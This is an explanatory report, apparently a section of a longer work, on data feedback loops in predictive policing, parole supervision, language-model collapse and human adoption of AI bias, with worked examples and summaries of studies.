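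Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. These duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

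In a parole dataset, the duties to examine data for bias and to make them suitable for their purpose could cover selective labels and uneven policing, which representative sampling alone would not correct.

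## Simulations and field studies of systems that shape their own training data

Correcting a dataset once may not be enough, because a system in use helps create the records that train its next version. If software sends patrols to an area, officers find more crime there, and the next forecast for that area rises. Researchers have studied this feedback loop most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past incidents to suggest where officers should patrol.

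### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents and finds 10 more, as it would have in the other district.

| | First district | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 2 days | 80 | 40 | 67% |
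| After 10 days | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After 50 days | 560 | 40 | 93% |

The first district looks worse every day although crime has not changed. Every new record describes a real incident, so an audit for false entries would find none.

The department can remove the drift by counting incidents per patrol day. After ten days in the first district, the patrol has recorded 100 new incidents, or 10 per day. The second district has no rate yet because nobody has patrolled it. If the patrol then spends a day there and finds 10 incidents, the two rates are equal. The correction therefore requires a log of where patrols went and at least some patrols in every district.

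### Simulated patrols in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated a loop using police records from Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company whose software forecasts crime for small squares of a city:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

λ(t) is the forecast rate of incidents in a square at time t, and μ is the square's long-term rate. The sum runs over earlier recorded incidents, which happened at times t_i. Each one raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Race does not appear in the formula, but neither does the time officers spent in the square.

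Lum and Isaac estimated real drug use in Oakland by combining a simulated population of the city with a 2011 national health survey. They found that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the areas outside them. Using the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. This result involves no feedback, because the records were already more skewed than drug use and the algorithm reproduced that skew.

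Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for other squares kept growing.

The 20% figure is an assumption, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made. Drug crime is also close to a worst case, since most software of this kind uses crimes that the public reports, such as burglary.

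### A proof and a correction

Whether a feedback loop runs away depends partly on how a police department allocates patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a department that chooses a district at random each day, with a probability equal to that district's share of the records. The records are represented as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each district. An officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

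When crime is equal, each district's long-run share is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With 60 and 40 balls, the first district's share averages 60% and usually ends up within about 5 points of that. The original skew persists but does not grow on average, and patrolling never reveals that the districts have equal crime.

The result changes if crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to district A and 10% of visits to district B. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is:

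n_A × λ_A / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. If the districts start with equal numbers of balls, the chance is 52.4%. This chance always exceeds A's current share of the balls, so that share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share eventually reaches 100%.

That can take an extremely long time. With rates this close and no records discarded, A's records would have to grow about 31 billion-fold before its share reached 90%. Larger differences in crime speed up the process, as does discarding old records, which PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts over 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% chance of being discarded each day. Estimated drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to one district, but in the simulation that district eventually received nearly all of them.

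Their correction discards some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system drops 90% of the incidents they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose the patrol in the example with 60 and 40 records now chooses its district at random in those proportions. District A adds an average of 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4 records a day, and B adds 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4. These equal additions dilute the original skew, and after 100 days A's share of the records averages about 52%.

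Reports from the public also limit the drift, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland district 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated year-long runs. The corrected forecasts varied widely around the correct share.

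All of this assumes that residents report the same fraction of crimes everywhere. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if they do not. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, software that used only victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes.

### Simulated patrols in Baltimore

A police department that gives up predictive software still needs another way to allocate patrols, such as hot spots policing, which sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared this method with PredPol's algorithm in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, which also describes the Bogotá study. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore using crimes from the city's records, with 40 or 400 officers, and ran each setting 20 times.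 Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three would detect 88%.

Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse in a longer run. In some settings, the algorithm and one version of hot spots policing gradually sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of a loop therefore depends on the city and its records. The simulation gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, so it leaves out differences in how willing residents are to call the police.

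### Arrests in a Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrests recorded during a randomised trial. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 by 500 feet. An algorithm selected the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the others. Officers did not know which had made the selection. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

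| Division | Arrests, analyst days | Arrests, algorithm days | Black or Latino, analyst days | Black or Latino, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 1,092 | 80% | 80% |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 1,531 | 72% | 72% |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 2,702 | 96% | 97% |

The counts cover Black, Latino and white people, and the figure for algorithm days in North Hollywood is adjusted because there were fewer such days. The racial make-up of arrests did not change significantly. This is good evidence that replacing these analysts' maps with the algorithm's had little immediate effect on who was arrested across a division.

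The evidence is weaker inside the boxes, where the maps should have the most effect. Arrests there roughly doubled on days when the algorithm drew the boxes, but arrests per reported crime did not rise. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes (71 of 102) and 76% in the algorithm's (158 of 208). With so few arrests, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

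The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop. Analyst days and algorithm days alternated within each division, so both followed the same history of patrols and crime reports, and any drift that built up over months would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both kinds of map. They warn that the result may not hold for software that uses data on arrests or on offences that police have discretion to pursue. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders conducted this research.

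### When patrols reduce the records

More patrols can also prevent crime, which makes a feedback loop correct itself. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found field evidence of this in an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019 the police changed which crimes PredPol used to choose its patrol boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol.

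Serious property and violent crime fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%, so software that uses burglary and robbery reports would tend to lower its forecast for a place after patrols go there. Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes. Traffic incidents appeared to rise by 0.8, although this result was only marginally significant. The software did not use traffic incidents, but if it had, its patrols would have raised its later forecasts.

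Jabri found that racial disparities in some arrests grew. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. The additional traffic arrests were disproportionately of Black people. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went and did not track how the forecasts changed over time. The study therefore provides evidence of effects that could drive a feedback loop, but not of a complete loop.

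### From patrols to parole supervision

Parole supervision could create a similar loop, because officers usually watch people with high risk scores more closely. Suppose 100 parolees have high scores and 100 have low scores, and 50 in each group break a condition, for example by using drugs. Frequent tests catch 80% of the violations in the high-score group, while occasional tests catch 40% in the low-score group. Officers therefore record 40 violations in the first group and 20 in the second. A developer who uses recorded violations as the training label would conclude that people with high scores were twice as likely to break the rules.

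Dividing each count by its detection rate gives 50 in both groups. A parole agency could estimate those rates by giving a random sample from each group the same number of tests. This problem affects new arrests less than drug tests or missed appointments, although an arrest is only a proxy for reoffending. The loop can also occur without retraining. Nevada's parole sheet adds points for an earlier revocation, so a violation found through close supervision can raise the same person's score years later.

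These figures are hypothetical. The feedback loop is plausible in parole, but none of the policing studies measures it there, so they cannot show how large it is among parolees. Ensign and colleagues say only that tools for predicting reoffending may have similar problems because of selective labels.

### Models trained on text that models wrote

Language models can influence their own training data because people publish generated text on web pages that developers later collect. Repeated training on such text can cause model collapse, in which a model first loses rare material and eventually produces text unlike the original data. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains this with a die. If ten rolls happen to include no 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never land on 2 again. A fair die has a 73% chance of missing at least one number in ten rolls. Text about uncommon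 combinations, such as female carpenters, could disappear similarly.

According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the first experiment to demonstrate collapse in a language model used OPT-125m, which has only 125 million parameters. The paper also cites evidence that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse.

Fresh human text helps, but the amount needed depends on the task. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a loop with no human data ends with the model producing a single outcome, while a mixed loop avoids this collapse if the share of generated data in each round is low enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stricter theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. The two results are compatible because a model can stop improving without collapsing.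 Developers can also try to remove generated text, but Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, show mathematically that data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering can work in some settings and fail in others.

Most of this research concerns the quality and variety of text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether differences between groups also grow. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating the process for five rounds. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the opening of a human-written biography, and in the other it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples.

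After each round, the model read real biographies and had to choose each person's profession from two related options, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap in the table summarises how much its success rate differed between men and women across professions. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, human openings | MMLU, human openings | Gender gap, human examples | MMLU, human examples |
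|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general performance does. The first round supports this, as the gap grew while MMLU scores hardly moved. Later rounds support it less clearly. With human openings, the gap jumped only after MMLU scores had fallen considerably. With human examples, it returned almost to its starting point as MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. On a separate test of gender stereotypes, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.8% of the time before the loop and 55.6% and 58.8% after it.

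These results were observed in real training, but the loop was artificial. The gap grew even though every generated biography in the first version began with human words. However, the researchers did not mix complete human biographies into the loop, as a developer could. The model is also tiny by 2026 standards.

### People who adopt a system's bias

A system can also change the people whose judgements later become training data. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports this effect in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was sadder or happier on average. Half the sets were sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

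The amplification came from noise in the answers. The network showed a 3-point bias when Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, but it answered "sad" every time when they trained it on random labels with the same bias. This is another example of the threshold effect, in which the model has no useful information.

A new group of participants then judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, were "sad". People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant change. Telling participants that the network was a person weakened its influence but did not remove it.

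In another test, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they adopted only a small part of its bias. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%.

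The experiments show that people learn a system's bias, but not how long the effect lasts. The main experiment also stopped before a second network could learn from people's changed answers. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that the full loop makes each generation of models more biased. They cite hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences and resisted only when the bias was extreme. This supports the step from system to person, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not measure the whole loop. Developers can also interrupt it. In the OLMo models, for example, post-training greatly increased the share of women in the answers.

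The evidence closest to parole comes from police officers who predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. *Racial Implications of Police-Algorithm Interactions* (Lee, 2025) found that officers moved their predictions towards an algorithm's when they knew the offender's race. Only Black officers significantly lowered their predictions after seeing the algorithm's assessment. A parole board might not adopt a tool's bias uniformly either, especially since judges often depart from the scores they see.
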